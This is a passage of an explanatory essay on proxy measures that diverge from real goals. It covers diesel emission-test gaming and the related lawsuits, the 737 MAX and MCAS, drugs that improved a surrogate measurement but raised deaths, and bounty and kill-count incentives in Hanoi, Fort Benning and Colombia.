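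Their figures also show roughly how much of the harm was built into the policy and how much came from the weak test. They found that diesel cars approved under the 2005 limit of 250 milligrams of NOx per kilometre emitted 3.2 times that amount, or 800 milligrams. A petrol car of the same age that met its own limit emitted at most 80, so the diesel cars emitted at least 720 more. The diesel limit permitted 170 of those 720 milligrams, and the other 550 came from the gap between emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Between the 2005 and 2014 standards, the limit fell by 68%, but emissions on the road fell by only about 43%.

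The weak test therefore did more damage than the policy of favoring diesel, at least for these cars. But the tax system had put many more of them on the road, so each flaw increased the harm from the other.

### Road tests and court cases

Since September 2017, new models sold in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads, with a portable analyser attached to the car. The trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers city streets, country roads and a motorway, so engineers cannot know the exact pattern of speeds in advance. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but the EU has since cut this to 1.1 times. Anenberg and colleagues expected road tests to bring emissions from the newest diesels down from 5.7 to about 4 times the limit. Later roadside measurements showed a much larger improvement, though millions of older cars are still in use.

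Courts still disagree about where lawful design ends and cheating begins. In London, about 1.6 million motorists are suing carmakers over alleged defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls outside the test. Judge Sara Cockerill gave the first main ruling in the High Court in July 2026, after a trial that examined cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan. In her summary of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), she noted that both sides accepted that the cars had to meet the test limits only during the test. She held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the controls work better during it. It was not enough to show that the controls worked less well on the road.

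Using that definition, the judge rejected most of the claims, but she ruled against a coolant setting in some Mercedes cars and a fuel-injection strategy in some older Peugeots and Citroëns. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for the motorists, says both detected the emissions test, as Volkswagen's software did. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the judge found the Mercedes setting did not make the emissions controls less effective.

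The EU's Court of Justice defines a defeat device more broadly. In 2022 it ruled against software that fully recirculated exhaust only between 15 and 33°C, because drivers in much of Europe would seldom get the full benefit. Cockerill declined to follow that line of cases. She added that under a broader definition she would have found a defeat device in cars from each of the main manufacturers on trial, though most of the allegations would still have failed. So the share of the deaths attributed to cheating depends partly on which court's definition is used.

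In October Cockerill refused the motorists permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers plan to ask the Court of Appeal directly for permission (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). The case is clearer for Volkswagen, which has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation. In May 2025 a German court convicted four of its former managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison.

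### The 737 MAX and its training target

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new version of its A320 that burned less fuel. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which was first approved in 1967. Airlines already employed thousands of 737 pilots, and Boeing wanted them to be able to switch to the new version, the MAX, with little retraining.

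The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has five levels of training for pilots who move between versions of an aircraft. At Level A, they may only need to read a bulletin. At Level B, they can take a computer course with a test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing wanted the training to be no more than 16 hours at Level B. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

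The main account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgments on Boeing are harsh, but it quotes extensively from the company's own emails and design records.

The target was reasonable in itself. Simulator time is expensive, and pilots who fly two versions of an aircraft are less likely to make mistakes if both handle alike. But the training level is supposed to reflect how much the finished aircraft differs from the old one. Once Boeing made a particular level a design requirement, its staff had a reason both to keep the differences small and to describe them as small.

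### Larger engines and MCAS

The 737 was designed in the 1960s to sit low, because passengers often boarded by stairs and crews loaded bags by hand. The engines on the previous model hung only 17 inches above the ground. The new engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. As a result, when the nose was already high, adding power pitched it up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, but the rules require the force to change smoothly.

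Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS swivelled the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This made the MAX handle more like the older 737, as both the flying rules and the training target required.

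MCAS originally acted only when the aircraft was also in a hard turn, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found similar handling problems at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that removed the hard-turn condition and let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

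### Why one sensor seemed enough

Aircraft designers decide how reliable a system must be by asking how bad its failure would be. They may accept a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one only once in a billion. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. It just meets the standard for a major failure. Two such sensors, if they fail independently, would both fail in the same hour with probability

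10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is good enough even for a catastrophic failure. One sensor was therefore acceptable only if a false MCAS command was no worse than major.

Boeing had put it in that class for normal flight, according to Indonesian investigators' 2019 report on the first crash. The company assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and correct it within about four seconds. The training target depended on the same assumption. If pilots could handle a false command with their existing training, the failure would not be catastrophic and they would need no further training.

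Boeing had evidence against this assumption from the start. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS command and judged the result "catastrophic". Company documents repeated the finding between 2015 and 2018, but Boeing never told the FAA, and no rule required it to. The simulator trials were also too easy because, as the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019, they moved the stabiliser without setting off the other alarms that a broken sensor would cause.

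In December 2015 a Boeing engineer with authority to check the design on the FAA's behalf asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 other staff asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues did not investigate these concerns properly, according to the committee, and nobody was required to report them to the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate more than once.

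### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

In May 2013 Teal listed the addition of MCAS among the risks to Level B training. Later that month a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe it, and noted that presenting it as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". One record included the line "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The group decided to keep calling it MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on older 737s.

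On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers had approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave the system out of the pilots' manual. He said it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. Boeing had earlier dropped a planned warning light for MCAS failure, from which pilots would at least have learned that the system existed.

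### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, worked out what was wrong and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta, but the captain did not record in the log that they had cut the power.

The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots fought it amid confusing alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

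A week later, Boeing sent airlines instructions that did not mention MCAS, and it did not name the system until 10 November. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 soon after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, but they were flying too fast to move it back by hand. The power then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

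Accident investigators also identified causes other than MCAS. The Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop in Florida had set the Lion Air sensor wrongly and that mechanics had probably not tested it after fitting it. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS, but American and French investigators objected that it said too little about how the crew had flown the aircraft. These criticisms are fair, but sensors do fail and crews do get confused, and Boeing had designed a system that needed a quick and correct response from pilots who mostly did not know it was there.

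### Boeing's account and the legal cases

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. Its lawyers told the committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly told the FAA about the system, using its name and describing it as new. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, had testified that manuals should tell pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, without details of how each system works. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS and that the system is technically part of Speed Trim. But an international panel of regulators found that the FAA had received this information in fragments, so its engineers did not see how much MCAS could do. There is a good case for short manuals, but the reasons recorded in the 2013 notes for keeping quiet about MCAS were cost and training.

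Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX's approval complied with regulations. If so, the regulations were also inadequate, because a company could follow them without disclosing that its own test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software activated wrongly in a simulator.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can overpower it. Pilots must also train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had designed the aircraft to avoid.

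In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors later said it had broken that agreement, but then made a new deal and asked the court to drop the case. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025, though he disagreed with dropping it, according to Wicho's *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025). Boeing has settled most of the families' lawsuits. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish-born United Nations employee who died on flight 302. His widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility in court for the crash, according to Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

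### What the two cases have in common

In both cases, people set a target early and then judged later decisions by whether they threatened that target. Carmakers chose diesel to meet the carbon dioxide target, then ran the NOx controls only as hard as they needed to pass the test. At Boeing, the training target affected how engineers corrected the plane's handling, what they called the correction and whether the company told pilots about it. Most of these choices looked minor, and different people made them over several years. The deaths were avoidable even with these targets, since the BMW X5 diesel was fairly clean on the road and the MAX already had a second sensor.

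Governments chose the carbon dioxide target for the public's benefit, but it did not account for the harm from diesel exhaust, which grew with every diesel sold. Boeing chose Level B training to sell aircraft, though the training level was partly meant to protect safety. Diesel exhaust slightly raised the risk of death for millions of people, so nobody can say which of them it killed. MCAS did no harm on nearly all flights, but it caused two crashes that killed everyone on board. Regulators took the MAX out of service within days of the second crash, whereas most of the diesels stayed on the road.

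## Why can a treatment improve a measurement and still kill patients?

Doctors testing a treatment can get much stronger evidence than the models behind the diesel death toll provide, because they can assign patients at random to the treatment or a placebo. The two groups then differ only by chance in age, habits and how ill they are, so if clearly more people die on the treatment, it is very likely the cause. Trials like this have shown that several treatments improved a measurement but killed patients.

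A *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory or clinical measurement used in place of survival or wellbeing to judge a treatment. Blood pressure, for instance, is used in place of strokes. A drug can lower blood pressure within weeks in most people who take it, but strokes take years to occur and most patients never have one. A trial that counts strokes therefore needs far more patients, time and money. If the drug works, patients also go without it until the trial ends.

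The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant full approval based on a surrogate known to predict benefit, as *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains. If the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval, a faster route introduced in 1992 for serious conditions. More than 300 drugs have taken that route.

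### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and in many survivors the lower chambers of the heart then produce extra, early beats. Most patients barely notice them, but doctors had found that people with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. The extra beats were a plausible cause, because one at the wrong moment might set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the muscle quivers and pumps no blood. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved flecainide and encainide, which suppressed extra beats very effectively. Doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing sudden death, although nobody had tested whether the drugs prevented it.

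The US government paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients. Every patient had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

Before randomising anyone, the doctors tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable recorder to check whether the extra beats went away. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits (75%) had a good response to encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine. Only they entered the main trial, where they received either an active drug or a placebo. This gave the theory its best chance, because everyone who went on to take a drug had already had their extra beats suppressed by one.

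The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for about every 21 people treated.

Most of the extra deaths were the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. Disturbed heart rhythm killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mainly shock after another heart attack, killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the results especially surprising because these patients started with only a moderate risk of dying from a rhythm disturbance.

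An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the harm. The patients' recordings looked better on the drugs. Fainting, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so patients usually had no warning symptoms that pointed to the drug. A doctor with 21 such patients would have expected 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.8 with them, and some heart attack survivors die whatever their doctor does.

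### Two paths from the drug to death

The drugs acted on the heartbeat, and through it perhaps on the risk of death. They also acted on the risk of death by some other path that had nothing to do with the number of extra beats. Suppose a drug changes the number of extra beats by *a*, each extra beat changes the risk of death by *b*, and the drug changes the risk by *c* through every other path. In the simplest model, the total change in risk is

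a × b + c.

A heart recording shows only how much a drug changes the number of extra beats, not how the drug affects the risk of death. Doctors thought they knew how much extra beats raised that risk from following heart attack survivors. But a badly scarred heart produces more extra beats and is also more likely to fail, so extra beats and deaths could go together even if the beats did no harm. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the drugs raised the death rate by about 4.8 percentage points over ten months. They also reduced extra beats, and since it is hard to see how extra beats could protect anyone, that reduction can only have lowered the risk or left it unchanged. The drugs' other effects must therefore have raised the death rate by at least about 4.8 points.

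Researchers never fully established how the drugs caused the extra deaths. Both drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of oxygen, a slowed signal can circle back and set off the rhythm the doctors feared. *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide* (1991) offers some support for this explanation. Long after the heart attack, the drugs raised the risk more in patients who had had a non-Q-wave attack, a type that tends to leave more living muscle in the damaged area, where it can lose its blood supply again.

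Patients who responded to the drugs had also seemed to do well, which may have misled doctors before the trial. In 1995 Sidney Goldstein and colleagues reported from CAST data that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of a rhythm disturbance than those whose extra beats were hard to suppress. Being easy to suppress was probably a sign of a healthier heart, but a doctor who compared responders with non-responders would have concluded that suppression saved lives.

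The trial continued with moricizine under a new design, described in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). The researchers recruited patients with weaker hearts, who had more to gain, and compared the drug with a placebo from the first dose. In the original design, everyone took a drug during the initial test period, so there was no comparison group for deaths in those weeks. The new comparison showed that moricizine killed patients within the first two weeks, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial in August 1991.

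Manufacturers withdrew encainide and moricizine, according to Wiki Journal Club. Flecainide is still sold for other rhythm disorders, but doctors should not give it to people with coronary heart disease. The journalist Thomas Moore estimated in *Deadly Medicine* (1995) that drugs of this type had killed about 50,000 Americans. The figure is rough because he extrapolated from the trial to prescriptions across the country.

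### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

Cholesterol travels in the blood inside several kinds of particle. People with more cholesterol in one kind, high-density lipoprotein (HDL), have fewer heart attacks, so HDL cholesterol is called "good" cholesterol. The drug company Pfizer developed torcetrapib to raise HDL by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of it.

The main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, and "bad" low-density (LDL) cholesterol had fallen by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because 93 people on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on the statin alone, as Philip Barter and colleagues reported in 2007. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events were also 25% more frequent on torcetrapib.

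Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, by about 5 points on average, and increased levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Earlier trials had shown a smaller rise in blood pressure, but Pfizer went ahead because it believed the large improvement in cholesterol would outweigh it. That was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it assumed that HDL itself protected people.

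Later research suggests that raising HDL does little or nothing to prevent heart attacks. Another drug of the same type, evacetrapib, more than doubled HDL in a trial of about 12,000 people without raising blood pressure as torcetrapib had. It neither increased deaths nor prevented heart attacks. Benjamin Voight and colleagues (2012) studied people who inherit a gene variant that raises HDL and found that they had no fewer heart attacks than others. Torcetrapib probably failed because raising HDL brought little benefit and the drug did separate damage.

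The fall in LDL is more troubling, because LDL is one of the best surrogates in medicine. In a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 heart patients published in 1994, 182 patients died on a statin that lowered LDL, compared with 256 on placebo. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, but it increased deaths.

### ACCORD and near-normal blood sugar

CAST and ILLUMINATE tested new drugs with unsuspected or underestimated effects. The ACCORD trial (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes) instead used familiar drugs and varied how intensively doctors pursued a familiar target.

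In type 2 diabetes, high blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Doctors track it with HbA1c, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. A healthy person's HbA1c is below 6%. Moderately lowering a high HbA1c helps patients. In a large British trial published in 1998, newly diagnosed patients who received more intensive treatment had a median HbA1c of 7.0% over ten years, compared with 7.9% for those who received ordinary care. The intensively treated patients had 25% fewer complications in small blood vessels and did not die at a higher rate.

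People with diabetes also have more heart attacks, and the risk rises with HbA1c, so it seemed sensible to aim for normal. ACCORD's researchers randomised 10,251 people, on average 62 years old, who had heart disease or a high risk of it. Doctors aimed for less than 6% in one half and between 7% and 7.9% in the other. Within a year the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%. The researchers ended the intensive treatment in 2008, after an average of three and a half years:

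| | Intensive target | Standard target |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,128 | 5,123 |
| Deaths from any cause | 257 | 203 |
| Non-fatal heart attacks | 186 | 235 |

The death rate was 22% higher in the intensive group, with a plausible range from 1% to 46%, so the evidence of harm is weaker than in CAST. Non-fatal heart attacks fell, so anyone who had judged the treatment only by HbA1c and these heart attacks would have recommended it.

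Lowering blood sugar was useful in moderation but harmful when taken to an extreme, at least for these patients. The evidence does not fit well with a simple threshold below which blood sugar becomes dangerous. Severe low blood sugar was about three times as common in the intensive group, but the researchers could not attribute most of the extra deaths to it. Matthew Riddle and colleagues reported in 2010 that the excess deaths occurred mainly among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c had stayed above 7%. In another trial, ADVANCE, doctors lowered patients' HbA1c to 6.5% more gradually and saw no increase in deaths.

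The danger may therefore have come from the effort to lower blood sugar rather than from the low level itself. If a patient's blood sugar would not come down, an ACCORD doctor with a target of 6% kept adding drugs and raising doses, while a doctor with a target of 7.9% could stop. Riddle's comparison was not randomised, and patients who resist treatment may be sicker anyway, so this is only a likely explanation. The British patients were also younger and healthier than ACCORD's, so fitting a single curve to the trials would not show the best blood sugar level.

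### What makes a surrogate trustworthy

It is not enough for a surrogate to predict the outcome, as extra heartbeats did. In 1989, the year of the first CAST results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. The treatment must affect the surrogate and the real outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The demanding condition comes on top of these:

P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate).

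Once we know a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received must not improve our prediction of the outcome. Two heart patients with equally few extra beats should have the same risk, whether a drug or luck produced the low count. In the simple model above, this means *c* is zero, a condition that encainide and flecainide clearly fail.

Checking this condition takes a trial that counts deaths, which people hoped to avoid by using a surrogate. Even if researchers detect no other path in that trial, one may still exist, and they need a very large trial to rule out a small one. Researchers also randomise the treatment, not the surrogate reading, so patients with the same reading in the two groups may differ in other ways, as those with easy and stubborn arrhythmias did. And a surrogate that meets the condition for one drug may not meet it for another, because *c*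 depends on the drug.

A more practical method compares many trials. Researchers plot each trial's effect on the surrogate against its effect on survival and check how closely the two effects correlate. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the thresholds used by the German institute that assesses treatments for the country's health system. The institute accepts a surrogate as highly reliable if the correlation is at least 0.85 even at the lower end of its margin of error, and rejects it if the upper end is no more than 0.70. These thresholds are strict, since differences in the surrogate account for 72% of the variation in survival effects between trials at a correlation of 0.85, and only 49% at 0.70. The check should be repeated for each class of drug, as torcetrapib shows.

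Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has served well as a surrogate. Researchers had earlier tried the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial, published in 1994, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms took the drug zidovudine either at once or only when their disease progressed. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher, but after three years 92% of that group were alive, compared with 94% of the others. Viral load did better in pooled trials of newer drug combinations. People whose viral load fell further were less likely to develop AIDS or die, and this held for different drugs. The virus causes the disease, and the drugs help by stopping it from multiplying, so most of their benefit has to come from lowering viral load. Viral load does not measure side effects, so researchers have to count those separately.

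### Drugs approved on surrogates

The FDA created accelerated approval when AIDS patients were dying before trials could finish. Today companies use it mostly for cancer drugs, with surrogates such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the drug benefits patients.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 179,000 American patients over 65 received drugs for 90 newly approved uses between 2012 and 2020, before confirmatory evidence was available. They gained about 76,000 years of life in total, or about five months each on average. But three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses that never showed a survival benefit, and 17% took them for uses that drug makers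 or the FDA later withdrew. Medicare, the public insurer, paid an extra $20.1 billion.

These estimates probably make the policy look a little better than it was, because when a prescription could have been for more than one use, the researchers assumed it was for the one that prolonged life. On the other hand, they did not count the benefit of drugs that relieve symptoms without prolonging life.

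Confirmation is often late or weak. Nearly half of the drug uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial, according to earlier research that Naci and colleagues cite, and more than half of the confirmations again relied on a surrogate. Delays also affect safety studies that the FDA orders for other drugs. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the agency approved in 2021 despite objections from its own experts. The manufacturer had to study side effects in 300 patients but had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. By then, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

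Surrogates are also common outside the accelerated route. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that over the past two decades, most approvals of adult cancer drugs were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of a surrogate. A regular approval does not normally require the company to confirm the benefit, whereas the accelerated route, despite its faults, at least formally acknowledges that the benefit still needs to be confirmed.

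### The dispute over Elevidys

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that holds muscle fibres together. Their strength usually peaks at about six, and later they need a wheelchair. Half die by about 41 even with the best care. Elevidys, made by the American company Sarepta, is a single infusion of a virus carrying a gene for a shortened version of the protein, micro-dystrophin. The surrogate measure was the amount of micro-dystrophin in the boys' muscles twelve weeks after the infusion.

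Doctors could at least observe that people with many extra heartbeats died sooner. They had no natural record linking micro-dystrophin to health, because nobody has the protein without receiving a gene therapy. A high reading showed that the gene had arrived and was working, but critics at Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy (2023) pointed out that nobody knew whether the protein would improve the boys' movement, or how much of it they would need.

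In a placebo-controlled trial of 41 boys, Elevidys did not produce a clear improvement on the main measure, a 34-point scale of tasks such as standing up and climbing a step. FDA reviewers recommended rejection. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's centre for gene therapies, overruled them in June 2023 and granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five. In that age group, treated boys improved by 4.3 points and those given a placebo by 1.9. The evidence linking higher protein levels to better movement came from eight treated boys.

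Marks, in *Center Director Decisional Memo*, made a serious case for early access to Elevidys. The damage to muscle is irreversible, so a boy who waits for a better trial may miss the only period in which the treatment could help him. Marks argued that when a disease is fatal and has few other treatments, it is reasonable to accept a greater risk of approving a useless treatment to reduce the risk of withholding one that works. Early access has helped patients before. Naci and colleagues mention imatinib, which greatly improved survival in one form of leukaemia. But Marks also cautioned that the infusion leaves antibodies that may prevent a boy from ever receiving another gene therapy of this type. He thought this was a particular concern for older boys, in whom Elevidys might also work less well.

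The confirmatory trial, with 125 boys aged four to seven, missed its main goal too. FDA's *Office Director Memorandum* gives the average gain as 2.57 points on Elevidys and 1.92 on placebo. The difference of 0.65 could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect one of 2.2. Among four- and five-year-olds the advantage was 1.3 points, about half of what Marks had relied on. Treated boys did get up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster than boys on placebo. Among boys who had muscle samples taken, those with more micro-dystrophin seemed, if anything, to do slightly worse, but too few were sampled to be sure.

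The reviewers again recommended rejection, and in 2024 Marks again overruled them. He gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. MedCity News noted that the randomised trials had not included anyone who could not walk, and the application had data on only eight such patients. His first decision was defensible given the urgency of the disease, but the extension is much harder to defend because he had explained in a memo a year earlier why older patients had less to gain and more to lose.

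In June 2025 the FDA announced that two boys who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment. The virus reaches the liver as well as the muscles, and measuring protein in muscle could not have revealed its effects on the liver. In November the agency withdrew approval for patients who cannot walk and required its strongest safety warning (FDA, 2025). Sarepta must now follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year to measure the risk to the liver.

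The dispute continues over boys who can walk. Muscular Dystrophy News' *New analysis tracks Elevidys outcomes 3 years after treatment* reports three-year results that Sarepta published in January 2026. The 52 treated boys scored 4.39 points higher on average than 73 similar untreated boys. That would be a large benefit if the therapy caused it, but the untreated boys came from outside the trial because everyone on placebo had switched to Elevidys after a year. Marks himself wrote in 2023 that such comparisons were not helpful, since the disease varies so much and care keeps changing.

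The FDA faces the same choice with other gene therapies. It had rejected one from Regenxbio for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease that damages the brain and other organs. Regenxbio had based its application on a fall in the level of a sugar in the fluid around the brain and spine. In June 2026 the agency agreed to let Regenxbio resubmit its application, which *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* (Gardner, 2026) describes as part of a wider retreat from recent rejections. Two months later the FDA halted testing of the therapy because investigators had found masses on the spines of five patients, according to *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026).

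## What happens when people are rewarded or punished by a number?

People, unlike drugs, often behave differently when a measurement decides their pay, their promotion or whether they keep their job. They may work harder towards the goal, but they may also neglect whatever nobody counts, or reach the number they need in some other way. In Colombia, soldiers murdered civilians to raise a count of dead guerrillas. At Wells Fargo, staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

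### Bounties on cobras, rats and pigs

The story behind the term "cobra effect", in which people in Delhi bred snakes to collect a bounty, illustrates how a bounty could fail, but it is probably not true. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term in 2001. In 2025 the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, looked for evidence and found no record of a cobra farm or of anyone prosecuted for running one. It traced the story to an 1873 newspaper article that only repeated an allegation. The Bombay Natural History Society had looked into the rumour in 1887 and thought it "highly improbable" that anyone bred cobras in captivity.

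The Hanoi rat bounty of 1902 did happen. French officials feared that ships and trains would bring plague from China, and rats were breeding in the city's new sewers. The historian Michael Vann found a file in the French colonial archives with more than a hundred sheets listing the rats killed each day in each district. He told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* that the daily total began at about 500 and at one point passed 20,000. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives the total for 21 June as 20,112.

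Hanoi's city hall paid about a penny for each rat tail because it did not want people handing in thousands of dead rats. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails. They then found villagers farming rats outside the city, and later a black market that moved rats around northern Vietnam to supply tails to Hanoi.

The bounty relied on three assumptions: that each tail meant a dead rat, that killing rats would reduce the rat population, and that a smaller population would mean less plague. People who cut off tails and released the rats undermined the first assumption, and people who farmed rats undermined the second. The records are incomplete but provide good evidence of this gaming. They do not establish that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats or more plague, because a count of kills does not measure how many rats were still alive.

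A bounty can also fail with little cheating. In 2007 and 2008 the US Army paid hunters $40 for each feral pig tail at Fort Benning in Georgia, and the number of pigs grew. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors, but Stephen Ditchkoff and colleagues, who studied the scheme, found more important causes. Hunters' bait fed the pigs, which then bred more successfully. Hunters also preferred to shoot large males, which hardly slows population growth because the remaining males can mate with many sows.

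### Rewards for killing in Colombia

When Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, the country had been fighting left-wing guerrillas for decades. The largest group, the FARC, kidnapped more than 21,000 people during the war. Uribe promised security, and the armed forces grew from about 160,000 to about 430,000 soldiers by the end of the decade. A population's safety is hard to measure from month to month, and commanders relied heavily on a simpler figure, the number of guerrillas killed in combat.

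The Vietnam War had already given reason to distrust this proxy. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) cites accounts of American officers setting quotas for enemy dead and soldiers counting dead civilians towards them.

A secret Colombian directive of November 2005 set out payments for killing or capturing members of illegal groups, seizing weapons and supplying information. The government intended the money for civilian informants, but the text did not exclude soldiers, and some collected it. The directive capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. No superior had to approve an operation beforehand, and soldiers could justify a death with intelligence gathered afterwards.

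Informal rewards had begun earlier and probably mattered more to most soldiers. Commanders gave leave, medals, training courses and promotion for kills. One soldier told Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, that his unit got 15 days' leave for a kill, and that soldiers tried to "earn" it as important holidays approached.

Some soldiers met the demand by murdering civilians. Julia Symmes Cobb reports that the killers tricked their victims, some of whom had an intellectual disability, by offering them jobs. The soldiers then murdered them and passed them off as dead guerrillas. They planted weapons on the bodies. In one case that the magazine *Semana* published, the dead man's boots were on the wrong feet. Colombians call these murders "false positives".

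The economist Canice Prendergast, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, advises against paying for performance when the same person diagnoses a problem and cures it. A Colombian patrol filled both roles, deciding who was a guerrilla and killing him, and it also wrote the report.

### What the comparison of municipalities found

Acemoglu and colleagues studied 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. They took their count of false positives from a Jesuit research centre that collects newspaper stories and reports from local clergy. They treated 2003 to 2008 as the period of strong rewards. The government ended those rewards after the press revealed that soldiers had abducted and killed 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá.

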